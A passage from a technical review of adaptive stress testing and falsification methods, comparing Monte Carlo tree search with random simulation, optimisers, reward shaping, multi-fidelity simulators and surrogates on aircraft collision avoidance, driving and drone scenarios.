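TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS gave its first instructions just as they crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer together. It then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots reacted, and a third time as the pilots followed the reversal, and the encounter ended in a near collision. TCAS and ACAS X both estimate the other aircraft's vertical rate from altitudes rounded to 25 feet, and Lee and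 colleagues suspect that ACAS X's better estimator helped it choose the right direction sooner.

### Random simulation with the same computing time

These results don't show that the tree was necessary. To test that, Lee and colleagues compared MCTS with random simulation on 100 encounters between two aircraft. They gave both methods the same amount of time on a laptop, rather than the same number of episodes, because maintaining a tree also takes time. MCTS found paths with higher returns, and it found near collisions in more encounters as the time limit rose. Random simulation found no near collisions at any of the limits.

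The result is convincing for a tester who wants to know whether a particular encounter can go wrong, but less so for one who just wants examples of near collisions. The official failure rate of about one in 5,700 comes from simulations that draw a new starting position for each run. At that rate, 200,000 random runs would contain about 35 near collisions. The searches that found near collisions in 18 encounters used the same number of episodes. The comparison is rough, because the official tests used a later prototype and may have modelled sensors and pilots differently. Still, random simulation seems to have struggled partly because it was limited to 100 starting positions, most of which may be very safe.

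Another advantage of tree search over random simulation is that it keeps searching for a more likely failure after it has found one.

### Six driving scenarios

Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, a Stanford University study sponsored by the insurer Allstate. They used six scenarios modelled on a US government database of pre-crash situations. The system under test was again the Intelligent Driver Model, and the disturbances were errors in the positions and speeds that the car perceives. Each method ran for 1,000 episodes with each of five random seeds. The table gives averages and standard deviations across the seeds.

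| Scenario | Episodes that fail, random (%) | Episodes that fail, MCTS (%) | First failure, random | First failure, MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing intersection | 0.54 ± 0.31 | 34.09 ± 24.12 | 84.0 ± 75.7 | 58.6 ± 32.5 |
| Head-on turn at T-junction | 3.18 ± 0.44 | 17.08 ± 21.72 | 70.8 ± 56.4 | 35.2 ± 37.7 |
| Left turn at T-junction | 10.6 ± 0.47 | 74.9 ± 4.33 | 15.2 ± 10.1 | 7.6 ± 12.0 |
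| Highway stopping | 2.16 ± 0.31 | 8.60 ± 8.40 | 36.0 ± 17.6 | 29.8 ± 19.7 |
| Highway merging | 0.16 ± 0.11 | 10.05 ± 15.91 | 207.3 ± 213.4 | 292.3 ± 170.8 |
| Pedestrian crosswalk | 18.86 ± 2.28 | 69.73 ± 11.43 | 5.8 ± 3.6 | 6.4 ± 7.7 |

MCTS had the higher average search failure rate in every scenario, but the difference is clear only at the crossing intersection, the left turn and the crosswalk. In the other three scenarios, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average or larger. On the highway merge, for example, MCTS averaged 10% with a standard deviation of 16%, which means it found many failures with one or two seeds and hardly any with the rest.

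MCTS showed no clear advantage in how quickly it found the first failure. It needed more episodes than random simulation on the highway merge and at the crosswalk, but with five seeds and such large spreads, none of the six differences can be distinguished from chance. This fits the way the search works, because a few dozen episodes fill in only the top of the tree, so most of the early disturbances are as random as those in random simulation.

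Moss and colleagues also seem to have left some runs out of the merging averages. Episode numbers are whole, so an average over five runs can only end in an even tenth, such as .2 or .4, but both averages end in .3. Probably one or two seeds produced no failure in 1,000 episodes, and they averaged over the others. If so, both methods look faster than they were, and the averages are a poor basis for comparing them.

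A high search failure rate is not necessarily useful either, because MCTS returns to the branch where it found a failure, and many later failures may differ only in their last few steps. For stress testing, the likelihood of the best failure matters more. MCTS did much better on this measure at the intersection, where the highest log-likelihood averaged −207 against −740 for random simulation, and on the highway merge, with −128 against −10,080. But random simulation averaged fewer than two failures per seed on the merge, so its best failure there came from a very small sample. Random simulation matched MCTS on highway stopping and had the better average on the head-on turn, at −24 against −33.

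These results used random rollouts. When Moss and colleagues replaced them with a learned policy on highway stopping, nearly every episode failed.

### Optimising a robustness score

Random simulation is a weak baseline for MCTS. Koren and colleagues compared MCTS with deep reinforcement learning at the crosswalk, but there are many other methods, which a survey by Corso and colleagues groups into optimisation, path planning, reinforcement learning and importance sampling. Some of these could not have run on ACAS X. Path planners, for instance, grow a tree towards randomly chosen states of the simulator. Lee and colleagues point out that this requires access to the state and a meaningful distance between two states.

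Optimisation methods usually start from a formal requirement, such as "the speed always stays below 120", and score each simulation by its robustness, the margin by which it satisfies the requirement. Here, robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the simulation, and a negative value means a failure. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the rules for longer requirements. "A and B" gets the lower of the two margins, "A or B" the higher, and "always A" the lowest margin for A at any time. Robustness serves much the same purpose as miss distance in AST. An optimiser changes the inputs step by step to reduce robustness, without considering how likely those inputs are.

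This approach can get stuck. One requirement on a simulated car with an automatic transmission is that the speed either stays below 100 for the first 29 seconds or stays above 65 for the last second. To violate it, the car has to exceed 100 and then brake hard. With $v_t$ for the speed, the robustness is

$$\rho=\max\Big(\min_{t\le 29}(100-v_t),\ \min_{29\le t\le 30}(v_t-65)\Big).$$

If the car holds a steady speed, the lowest score is 17.5, at a speed of 82.5. Driving slightly faster throughout raises the second margin and driving slightly slower raises the first, so an optimiser that only tries small changes to the overall speed will stop there, although a very different sequence would violate the requirement.

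Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, used a tree to escape such traps. (A hybrid system combines discrete steps, such as gear changes, with continuous motion.) They divided the 30 seconds into five segments and the range of throttle and brake settings into 15 regions. Each branch of the tree selects a region for one segment. An ordinary optimiser then searches for the best exact settings within the regions chosen so far, and can use the full range in the remaining segments. This search replaces the random rollout, so each new node requires many simulations.

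The design also avoids two difficulties with MCTS-SA. First, each region covers a range of inputs and has neighbouring regions, so the optimiser can make a promising input slightly stronger, which is impossible with seeds. Second, the program divides robustness by the largest value in the tree before adding the exploration bonus, so $c$ does not have to match the units of the requirement. Each node stores the lowest robustness found below it, so the search backs up the best value instead of the mean.

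Zhang and colleagues compared this method with random inputs and with Breach, an established tool that runs the optimiser without a tree. The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded when the method and Breach both used CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws batches of inputs and shifts its sampling towards the best of them.

| Requirement to violate | Random | Breach | Tree and optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
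| Speed stays below 120 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed is at least 20 in third gear | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed does not stay between 53 and 57 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed below 100 for 29 s, or above 65 in the last second | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Engine speed does not drop suddenly | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Air-fuel ratio stays within 5% of its target | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Air-fuel ratio is never off by more than 1% for 4 s | 10 | 3 | 7 |
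| Robot does not reach its target slowly enough | 4 | 10 | 10 |

With the tree, the optimiser succeeded at least as often as without it on all eight requirements, and the gains came on those where Breach often failed. The tree also slowed the search. For example, holding the speed between 53 and 57 took an average of 697 seconds with the tree and 194 without it. Random inputs beat both methods on the requirement about lasting errors in the air-fuel ratio, which suggests that the robustness score led the optimiser away from the failures. Random inputs also beat Breach on the third-gear requirement, where the score gives no guidance until the car is in third gear because the gear counts only as right or wrong.

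Some of tree search's gain may come simply from making several attempts. All the methods had about 900 seconds, but Breach's successes on the engine-speed requirement took 75.5 seconds on average. All three must therefore have come within 227 seconds, and 900 seconds would allow three attempts of that length. If each attempt had a 30% chance, at least one would succeed in about 66% of trials. Tree search succeeded in nine of ten, but with so few trials the difference from 66% could be chance. Zhang and colleagues also chose their method's settings because they worked well on these same requirements, and they warn that its performance depends heavily on those settings.

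Even so, the experiment is a harder test for tree search than a comparison with random simulation alone, and tree search passed. The result doesn't show that MCTS-SA would do as well, because the method tested here relies heavily on the optimiser.

More recent work tends to replace the simulator with a model that takes less computation for part of the search. The decision-tree method of Kundu and colleagues first runs random simulations and fits a decision tree that predicts robustness from the inputs. It then picks a leaf where the tree predicts failure, or the leaf closest to failure if there is none. The conditions that lead to this leaf might be, for example, that two of the inputs lie below certain values. The method runs new random simulations that meet those conditions, adds them to the data and refits the tree. Like MCTS, it concentrates simulations in promising parts of the input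 space. But it chooses how to divide that space from the data and can split on an input at any point in time, while MCTS has to work forwards from the start of the simulation.

They tested it on benchmarks from the 2024 round of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification and falsification tools, and reported promising results for efficiently finding several failures of the same requirement.

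Kundu and colleagues also offer a version with a neural network that imitates the whole system. For the automatic transmission, they generated 10 million rows of data in about 21 minutes and trained the network for four hours, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for a complete search on a version of the same benchmark. The same network can be used for many requirements, though, because it learns the system's behaviour rather than the score for one requirement. A failure found with the network may not be a failure of the system, so the method replays each one in the real simulator and excludes the false ones.

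### Drones and other recent uses

Two members of Zhang's team later applied tree search to drones. *TUMB at the SBFT 2024 Tool Competition* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that uses MCTS to place obstacles of different sizes in a drone's path. The competition's task is to find layouts that trigger unsafe behaviour in the drone's navigation software. Each further level of the tree represents an added obstacle rather than a time step, and the search fixes the whole layout before the drone takes off.

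Placing obstacles is a less natural fit for tree search than an aircraft encounter. The order in which the program places two obstacles doesn't affect the flight, so unless it merges identical layouts, the same layout can appear on two branches, with its visits split between them. With only a few obstacles, the tree also has only a few levels, and tree search works best on long sequences where early choices limit later ones.

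A much simpler generator from the following year uses no tree. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a program that places one obstacle at random across the flight path and a second close to it, at right angles. The second is 1.75 times as long as the first, to make it hard for the drone to fly around. A fast, simplified simulator then evaluates the layouts. The random choices are mainly the size, angle and position of the first obstacle, so there is little for a tree to search. Direct comparisons between such programs are still small. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 UAV Testing Track* (2025) lists only two submitted tools and a baseline, on three case studies, for that year's drone competition.

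*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) also searches without a tree. A constrained random generator proposes pairs of obstacles described by ten numbers, and a trained model predicts how close the drone will come to them. Over 100 rounds, the program keeps a set of layouts with low predicted clearance and replaces layouts when doing so makes the set more varied, whereas AST does not reward variety. The program runs the detailed simulator only on the final set.

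Recent work on AST has also moved away from tree search. The ship and truck studies of 2026 both use neural networks instead. Tree search is still used for related problems in aviation. *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses it to choose manoeuvres in flight tests, and cites earlier work that used it to falsify flight control laws.

*ICR-Drive* (2026) tests driving systems that take instructions in ordinary language. It changes the wording of the instruction while keeping the surroundings the same, and cites AST as a related method for finding failures. To apply AST here, a tester would need a disturbance model that gives the probability of each wording. If the car receives only one instruction, at the start of the drive, the tree would have just one level, and the search would reduce to the slot-machine problem from which UCT takes its exploration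 bonus.

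## How can simulations be saved without a learned guide?

How much a tester gains from a better search depends on what each simulation costs. If every episode runs from the initial state to the end, a search takes roughly

$$T=n\,(t_{\text{reset}}+L\,t_{\text{step}}),$$

where $n$ is the number of iterations, $L$ the number of simulator steps in an episode, $t_{\text{step}}$ the computing time for one step and $t_{\text{reset}}$ the time it takes to return the simulator to its initial state. The formula leaves out the work of maintaining the tree, which matters only if the simulator is very fast.

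An aircraft search with 2,000 iterations of 50 steps each runs 100,000 simulation steps. If each step takes one second to compute and resets take no time, the search takes 27.8 hours. Detailed simulators can be much slower. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) needed ten hours to run 4,060 steps of DriveSim, a driving simulator from NVIDIA. At nearly nine seconds per step, a search of 100,000 steps would take more than ten days.

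### Saved states against replay

MCTS-SA spends part of that time replaying the simulation to return to a node. If the simulator can save its full state, the program can load a copy stored at the node instead. For a new node at depth six, this removes six of the iteration's 50 steps. If every iteration were like that, the search would still take 88,000 seconds, or 24.4 hours, because the rollout takes the other 44 steps.

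Loading a saved state also takes time, and in this example it is faster than replay only if it takes less than six seconds. The program may have to keep up to 2,000 saved states, and each one must include the internal memory of the system under test, which is hard to save if that system is a sealed program.

Saved states help more when resets are slow. If restarting the simulator takes 30 seconds, 2,000 resets add 16.7 hours, and loading a copy into a running simulator could avoid most of that. Saved states also help when iterations start late in an episode. An iteration that begins 40 steps in has only ten steps left to compute, and 2,000 such iterations take 5.6 hours.

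### One call per flight plan

In some problems the slow part doesn't have to run at every step. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested the trajectory predictor of a commercial flight management system that was still in development. The predictor takes a flight plan and works out the path that the autopilot will follow. They counted a failure when the predictor's length for a turn differed by more than ten feet from the length implied by the turn's radius and angle.

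The search built routes from San Francisco to Los Angeles out of 12 waypoints, one per step. Each seed fixed the direction and distance from the previous waypoint to the next, along with the wind there. The predictor works on complete plans, so the program collected all 12 waypoints, called the predictor once at the end of the rollout and passed the reward back up the tree. Calling it on every partial plan would have taken up to 12 calls per episode, or up to 60,000 for the whole search instead of 5,000.

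Moss and colleagues made two other changes to the tree search. The program cached the state that follows each branch, so it did not have to generate the same waypoint twice. This probably saved little, since waypoints are quick to generate and the predictor doesn't run during selection. They also changed the rollout to use the best seed found so far, instead of a random one, halfway through the route. Rollouts that started past halfway stayed fully random.

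They compared the search with random simulation, with routes from a navigational database, and with the cross-entropy method, which draws batches of routes and shifts its sampling towards the best of them. Each method ran for 5,000 episodes.

| Method | Failures | First failure at episode |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the database | 0 | – |
| Random simulation | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
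| MCTS | 4,394 | 61 |

The last column is weak evidence. At a rate of five failures in 5,000 episodes, random simulation would take 1,000 episodes on average to find its first, but it would still find one by episode 61 about 6% of the time. Moss and colleagues also observed that MCTS behaved much like random simulation at first and began to exploit the failures it had found only at around episode 500. Before that, the miss distance gave it little guidance. Their average score for random routes converts to a typical discrepancy of about two inches, while one failing turn ran about three nautical miles too far. Small differences among passing routes are a poor guide to failures when the jump between passing and failing is that large.

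The total of 4,394 also overstates what the search found. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly. Inserting the seed probably multiplied these failures, because a seed fixes a waypoint's distance from the previous one. If that distance is almost zero, the two waypoints will nearly coincide wherever the program inserts the seed. Moss and colleagues credit the insertion with speeding up the search, but they did not run the tree without it, so its share of the gain is unknown.

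Their reward may have contributed too. They replaced the usual AST reward with a single payment at the end of the episode,

$$R=\begin{cases}100\,(\log p-d) & \text{if the route fails}\\ \log p-d & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the whole route and the miss distance $d$ is negative for failures. For 12 typical waypoints under their disturbance model, $\log p$ is about −240. A turn three nautical miles too long then scores about 51,000. But a turn that is 20 feet too long, also a failure, scores about −17,000, far below the −650 or so of an ordinary harmless route, because the factor of 100 multiplies a negative number. The reward therefore steers the search away from small failures and towards gross ones. Their exploration constant was 10, which adds at most about 29 points to a branch with one visit, so once the search had found a gross failure it had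 little reason to try anything else.

Moss and colleagues also report that the failures from MCTS were more likely than those from random simulation, with a relative value of 13.1. They define this value as a ratio of log-likelihoods, but the numbers do not fit that definition. Both log-likelihoods are negative, so a ratio of 13.1 would mean that MCTS's failures were far less likely. The value for the cross-entropy method, $4.5\times10^{-161}$, looks more like a ratio of plain likelihoods. On that reading, MCTS's failures were about 13 times as likely as those from random simulation.

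Even so, only MCTS found some failures in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one case they were 486 feet apart. A developer who fixed only the handling of duplicate waypoints might leave that fault in place. Moss and colleagues say that each case would need to be tested on the full system, including the aircraft's dynamics and guidance, to determine whether it would matter in flight.

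### Rewarding each step towards a failure

A search can also save time by needing fewer episodes. In the usual AST reward, the miss distance counts only at the end of an episode, so the search gets no earlier reward for bringing a car steadily closer to a pedestrian. Reward shaping adds a reward at every step so that the search gets feedback on its progress sooner.

The danger is that the added rewards change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The tester assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and for each step from $s$ to $s'$ adds

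$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They proved that rewards of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged, and that any other added reward may change it unless the tester knows more about the problem.

Moss and colleagues used this method in their 2021 driving tests. They set the potential to minus the miss distance and did not discount, so each step earned the amount by which the distance had shrunk, $d(s)-d(s')$. Over an episode with states $s_0,\dots,s_N$ the added rewards sum to

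$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big(d(s_t)-d(s_{t+1})\big)=d(s_0)-d(s_N).$$

Each intermediate distance is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. When a car approaches a pedestrian and then swerves away, the retreat subtracts the same reward that the approach added.

This leaves very little for tree search to use. The rollouts run to the end of the episode, and the backup passes on only the total return from each branch. For a node at step $k$, shaping adds $d(s_k)-d(s_N)$ to every return. UCT only compares branches that leave the same node, and these share the first term, so only the final distance can affect its choice. The original reward already subtracts that distance when an episode ends without a failure. Shaping subtracts it a second time, and the tester could get the same effect by doubling the weight on that distance.

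The added term can change how failures are ranked if the distance is not zero when the episode stops. Moss and colleagues measured the distance between the centres of the two vehicles, which is still above zero when the bodies touch. Suppose one path ends in a rear-end collision with the centres 4.5 m apart and a log-likelihood of −20, and another ends in a side collision with the centres 2 m apart and a log-likelihood of −21. The rear-end collision scores higher under the original reward. With shaping, the scores become −24.5 and −23, plus the same constant, so the side collision scores higher even though it is less likely.

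The apparent contradiction with the 1999 proof arises because the proof needs an extra condition when episodes end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. Without a discount, shaping adds the end state's potential to the total, so the state with no reward scores 1,000 and the better one scores 110. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Ng and colleagues had required the shaping reward to be zero in goal states, but Grześ shows that this is not enough, because a goal state's potential also affects the reward for the step into it.

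With Grześ's correction, the added rewards in the driving tests would sum to $d(s_0)$ for every episode. Shaping would then preserve the optimum, but it would no longer help, because a tree search with full rollouts and the same random numbers would run the same episodes with or without shaping.

Moss and colleagues did not set the final potential to zero, so shaping could have changed the results. They ran MCTS with and without shaping on their six driving scenarios, using the same five random seeds. At the crossing intersection, the results were identical to the last digit. Across the six scenarios and three measures (search failure rate, first failure and highest log-likelihood), eight of the 18 averages did not change, nine improved and one got worse. All the changes were smaller than the spread between seeds.

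The largest apparent gain was on the highway merge, where the average first failure moved from episode 384 to 292. The second average probably leaves out runs without a failure, so the two averages may cover different runs. Moss and colleagues interpret the results as a small improvement, but the algebra gives no reason to expect one beyond the effect of the doubled penalty.

Shaping can help programs that learn from individual steps instead of complete episodes. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with value estimates based on the potential. In MCTS, the first visit to a branch normally overwrites any initial estimate, so starting with such estimates doesn't help either.

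It could also matter if the tester stops rollouts early. In the example from the cost model, stopping ten steps after a node at depth six would reduce the search from 27.8 hours to 8.9. The distance where the rollout stops would then serve as an estimate of everything left unsimulated. Setting the potential to zero there, as Grześ's condition requires, would discard that estimate, so the tester has to choose between keeping the condition's guarantee and using the distance to guide the search. Distance is also a crude forecast, and a value network replaces it with a prediction learned from earlier runs.

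### Starting in a cheaper simulator

How long a step takes depends on how much of the world the simulator models. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer search a fast simulator first and use the failure they find to guide a search in a slower one. Their method trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, so their figures do not apply directly to tree search, but most of the saving comes from where the episodes start.

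The second search uses the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen devised in 2018 to learn a video game from a single demonstration. Here the demonstration is the failure found in the fast simulator. The program replays the disturbances from that failure in the slow simulator, which gives a path that may or may not end in a collision. It then starts new episodes ten steps before the end of that path and trains the network until one of them ends in failure. Next it moves the starting point back four steps and trains again, and it repeats this until it reaches the beginning. The network only has to learn a few new steps at each stage, because it has already learned how to reach a failure from the previous starting point.

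Early stages have short episodes, which also makes it cheap to give up on a failure that exists only in the cheap simulator. If the program moves the starting point back five times in a row without finding a failure, it rejects the demonstration. (All of the case studies ended in a failure, so they do not show how well this test works.)

The short episodes save work only if the simulator can start partway through a path. If it can only replay from the beginning, it has to run 40 steps of a 50-step path before each ten-step episode, so episodes in the early stages take as much work as full simulations. Saved states can remove 80% of the work here, compared with 12% in the tree-search example.

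Koren and colleagues tested the method on the pedestrian crosswalk with several pairs of simulators. The table gives the number of steps to the first failure. In the last column, the program started with the network trained in the simulator that takes less compute, instead of a new one.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Steps in cheap simulator | Direct search in expensive one | Backward algorithm, new network | Backward algorithm, network carried over |
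|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter on noisy pedestrian measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No lidar-based perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | – |

The slower simulator always ran fewer steps than in a direct search, but the total across both simulators was not always lower. With the noise filter and a new network, the two searches together took 130,600 steps, nearly three times as many as the direct search. In that setting, they save time only if a step in the faster simulator takes less than about 23% as long as a step in the slower one. With lidar, they would save time even if both kinds of step took equally long. Koren and colleagues report one number per setting and no spread, so the exact percentages could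 easily change in another run.

For DriveSim, they first ran 265,450 steps in their own simple simulator, then found a failure in 4,060 DriveSim steps. They give no figure for a direct search in DriveSim. If a direct search needed as many steps as the one in the first row, it would take about four and a half days instead of ten hours.

Carrying over the network was faster in every case that can be compared in the table, but Koren and colleagues mention several other cases where the carried-over network found no failure and a new one did. They suspect that training in the less computationally demanding simulator had left the network with too little variation in its choices. They recommend trying the carried-over network first and switching to a new one if it finds no failure.

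A failure in the high-fidelity simulator that has no close match in the low-fidelity one is a bigger problem, because the search starts in the wrong place and may never reach it. Koren and colleagues accept this risk because they want one likely and instructive failure, but they note that missing such failures could badly distort an estimate of the total failure probability. The backward algorithm's failures scored higher than those from direct search in every case. However, that comparison seems to cover only the first failure each method found, and a longer direct search might have found higher-scoring ones.

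Tree search could use the same idea by building a small tree from a late point on the path, then from earlier points. It would have to transfer the disturbances instead of the seeds, unless both simulators draw their random numbers in the same order. For example, when the time step changed from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds, Koren and colleagues repeated each disturbance five times. Seeds can't be converted this way, because repeating a seed in a different simulator may produce a different disturbance.

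### States that people mark as dangerous

A person watching a simulation can often tell that a situation is dangerous before anything goes wrong. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, used such judgements in a tree search. They tested a neural network that drives a car on a three-lane highway with 40 other vehicles. At each step, the search chose one of five actions, such as braking or changing lanes, for each of the eight nearest vehicles, which gives 390,625 combinations.

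People labelled recorded states as dangerous or safe, and Du and Driggs-Campbell trained a classifier on the labels. At each step before the end of an episode, the search then received the reward

$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu+\sigma^2 h(s),$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted probability of danger, $\sigma^2$ the uncertainty of that prediction and $\beta$ a weight. When the classifier is unsure, the reward relies more on $h(s)$, a measure based on the gap to the car ahead. (As printed, a larger gap earns more, so they presumably subtract it.)

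The first version used no human labels and treated a state as critical if the driving network predicted a much better result for its best action than for an average one. This hardly changed the failures found. The gap between the best and average actions can be large when a car has neighbours on both sides and only one good action, even if it is at a safe distance. The gap is small in the last moment before a crash, when all actions are about equally bad. With human labels, the failures contained more unsafe driving. In one of two starting situations, the median share of time steps that broke the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules rose from 21% to 32%.

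Du and Driggs-Campbell did not measure whether the labels reduced the number of simulations needed, and their reward could work against saving simulations. It adds points for every dangerous step, so a long dangerous episode scores higher than one that leads quickly to a crash. It also omits the probability of the disturbances, so the search no longer looks for the most likely failure.

Their searches always started from the normal initial state. A tester could instead save the states that experts mark as dangerous and start new searches there. If a marked state came 30 steps into a 50-step episode, 2,000 iterations would take 11.1 hours in the example from the cost model. The score would have to include the log-likelihood of the first 30 steps, or an extremely unlikely path to the marked state would score as well as an ordinary one. The search could find only failures that pass through states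 the experts marked.

### Replacing the simulator with a model

A surrogate is a model that imitates the simulator, or predicts its outcome, with a fraction of the computation. Results differed widely between the two surrogate methods that Kundu and colleagues published in 2025. One uses a decision tree to predict only how close a run comes to violating a requirement, and it found failures for 33 of 37 benchmark requirements. The other uses a neural network to imitate the whole system. It found failures for 14 requirements and could not handle the form of 13 of the others.

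On a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, the decision-tree method took an average of 537 seconds, of which 470 went to generating the first set of simulations and 0.2 to fitting the surrogate tree. For the same system, the neural network needed 3.5 million rows of data and 1.4 hours of training, and then found no failure within the one-hour limit. Each row records one moment of a simulated run, so a simulator that took one second per step would need 40 days to produce that much data. Imitating the whole system therefore makes sense only if the simulator is already fast.

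The decision-tree method generally needed more simulations than the other tools in the comparison. On one requirement about the distance between cars, it used 170 on average, while nine of ten competing entries used between 3 and 61. It did better on a few requirements that most of the other tools could not violate, and at finding further failures after the first. On the F-16 system, finding one failure took 400 simulations and finding 50 took 500.

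The drone-testing programs of 2025 and 2026 also rely on faster surrogates for the detailed simulator. Neither they nor Kundu and colleagues use a search tree, but MCTS could run its 2,000 episodes on a surrogate and replay the best 100 in the detailed simulator. At 50 seconds per episode, the replays would take 1.4 hours.

Such replays catch paths that fail only in the surrogate, but they miss paths that the surrogate wrongly predicts are safe, because the search passes over those paths and the real simulator never runs them.

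## What does the rollout policy do, and what changes when it is learned?

A faster simulator runs each episode in less time, while a better rollout policy is meant to make each episode more useful for finding failures. In the aircraft searches, the rollout policy drew more than 45 of the 50 disturbances in a typical full-length episode.

The rollout policy affects the search in two ways. The return from a rollout gives a new node its first score, and the score depends almost entirely on rollouts while the node has few visits. A rollout also simulates the system under test, so it can itself end in a failure, and Lee and colleagues expect the best path of a search to come from a rollout. A chess program needs only the scores, because it picks a move and discards the simulated games.

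A rollout that stops early can provide a score, but it can find only the failures that happen before it stops. Koren and Kochenderfer run rollouts to a fixed depth that the tester has to choose. For the crosswalk, Koren and colleagues tried episodes of 50, 75 and 100 steps, found that only 100 covered the whole scenario, and let the search go 100 steps deep.

### Drawing from the disturbance model

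Rollouts usually draw their disturbances from the disturbance model. In their 2021 driving study, Moss and colleagues call the resulting score unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average for a system under ordinary disturbances. But ordinary disturbances rarely cause failures. In the highway-stopping scenario, 2.16% of random episodes failed, and at that rate six rollouts include a failure only about 12% of the time. When none of the rollouts fails, the program has to rank branches by miss distance and likelihood alone.

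Random draws also add unnecessary noise, which makes the failures they find less probable. At the crosswalk, a random draw of the six Gaussian disturbances has an average Mahalanobis distance of about 2.35. The reward that Koren and colleagues used subtracts nothing for a step without any disturbance, but it subtracts about 1.2 for each step with a random draw, or up to 120 over 100 steps, even if the noise did not contribute to the collision.

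Koren and colleagues compared MCTS with a neural network trained to choose the disturbances without tree search. The network found failures that were more likely to occur, and it used fewer simulator steps. They attribute much of the difference in likelihood to the noise that MCTS accumulates over a long episode. Another difference is that the network received the relative positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrians, while MCTS had only the list of seeds.

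### Rules written by hand

A tester can avoid the accumulated noise by adding no disturbances once the episode leaves the tree. Li, Deng and Sun (2026) do something similar in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*. They search over the steering and acceleration of one vehicle in traffic at four accident-prone sites in Hong Kong, modelled in the open-source simulator SUMO. During rollouts, the vehicles follow an extended version of the Intelligent Driver Model.

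When the chosen vehicle followed that model from the start, it never collided. A rollout should therefore end in a collision only if the tree has already created a situation where normal driving cannot avoid one. This makes the score easy to interpret, but the tree has to find most of the actions that cause a failure. Li and colleagues report collisions in 85% of their searches, so a few odd manoeuvres were usually enough here. The method would probably miss a failure that requires odd behaviour for more steps than the tree is deep.

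A hand-written rule can also steer rollouts towards a failure, as in the flight-planning search, where the rule repeated the best seed halfway through a route. But the tester has to guess in advance what kind of disturbance will help cause one.

### Training a policy before the search

Moss and colleagues instead have a neural network learn the rollout policy. A reinforcement learning method first searches for failures on its own and produces a policy. MCTS then runs as usual, except that it draws the disturbances in each rollout from that policy.

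The policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. The network takes a state and outputs a probability distribution over disturbances. The program runs a batch of episodes with disturbances sampled from this distribution and estimates an advantage $A$ for each disturbance, which is the return that followed minus the return expected from that state. It then adjusts the network to make disturbances with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

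A batch of episodes is a poor guide to a policy very different from the one that produced it, so PPO limits each adjustment. Let $r$ be the probability of a disturbance under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $r$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the program gains nothing by making a good disturbance more than 20% more probable in one update. Koren and colleagues used an earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, which instead limits a measure of the overall difference between the old and new distributions.

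Learned rollouts do not change the AST objective. The policy determines which disturbances the program tries, but the reward still uses their probability under the disturbance model, so it penalizes unlikely disturbances as much as before. Learned rollouts require a simulator that accepts disturbances as input. A simulator that accepts only seeds would keep sampling disturbances from the disturbance model, regardless of what the network had learned.

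### Miss distance as a substitute for the state

A policy network also needs an input at every step. In the driving scenarios, the true state is eight numbers: two position coordinates, a heading and a speed for each of the two road users. If the simulator doesn't expose them, the program can use the history of disturbances, as MCTS-SA does with its seeds. But that history grows with every step, and seeds have no meaningful order for a network to learn from. Koren and Kochenderfer used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. According to the documentation for AST Toolbox, a software package for stress testing, using the simulator's state can be faster and more efficient when it is available.

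Moss and colleagues tried two simpler inputs, the miss distance and its rate of change, as proxies for the hidden state. In a related course project, Moss restricted a collision prediction model to the same two inputs because adaptive stress testing (AST) already requires a miss distance, and the rate can be calculated from it. The system under test therefore remains a black box.

Each proxy leaves out a lot. At a distance of 20 m, the car could be about to hit the vehicle ahead or waiting safely behind it. A closing speed of 10 m/s is harmless at 200 m but probably dangerous at 5 m. A network that receives only one of these numbers must respond the same way to situations that call for different disturbances.

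### The highway-stopping test

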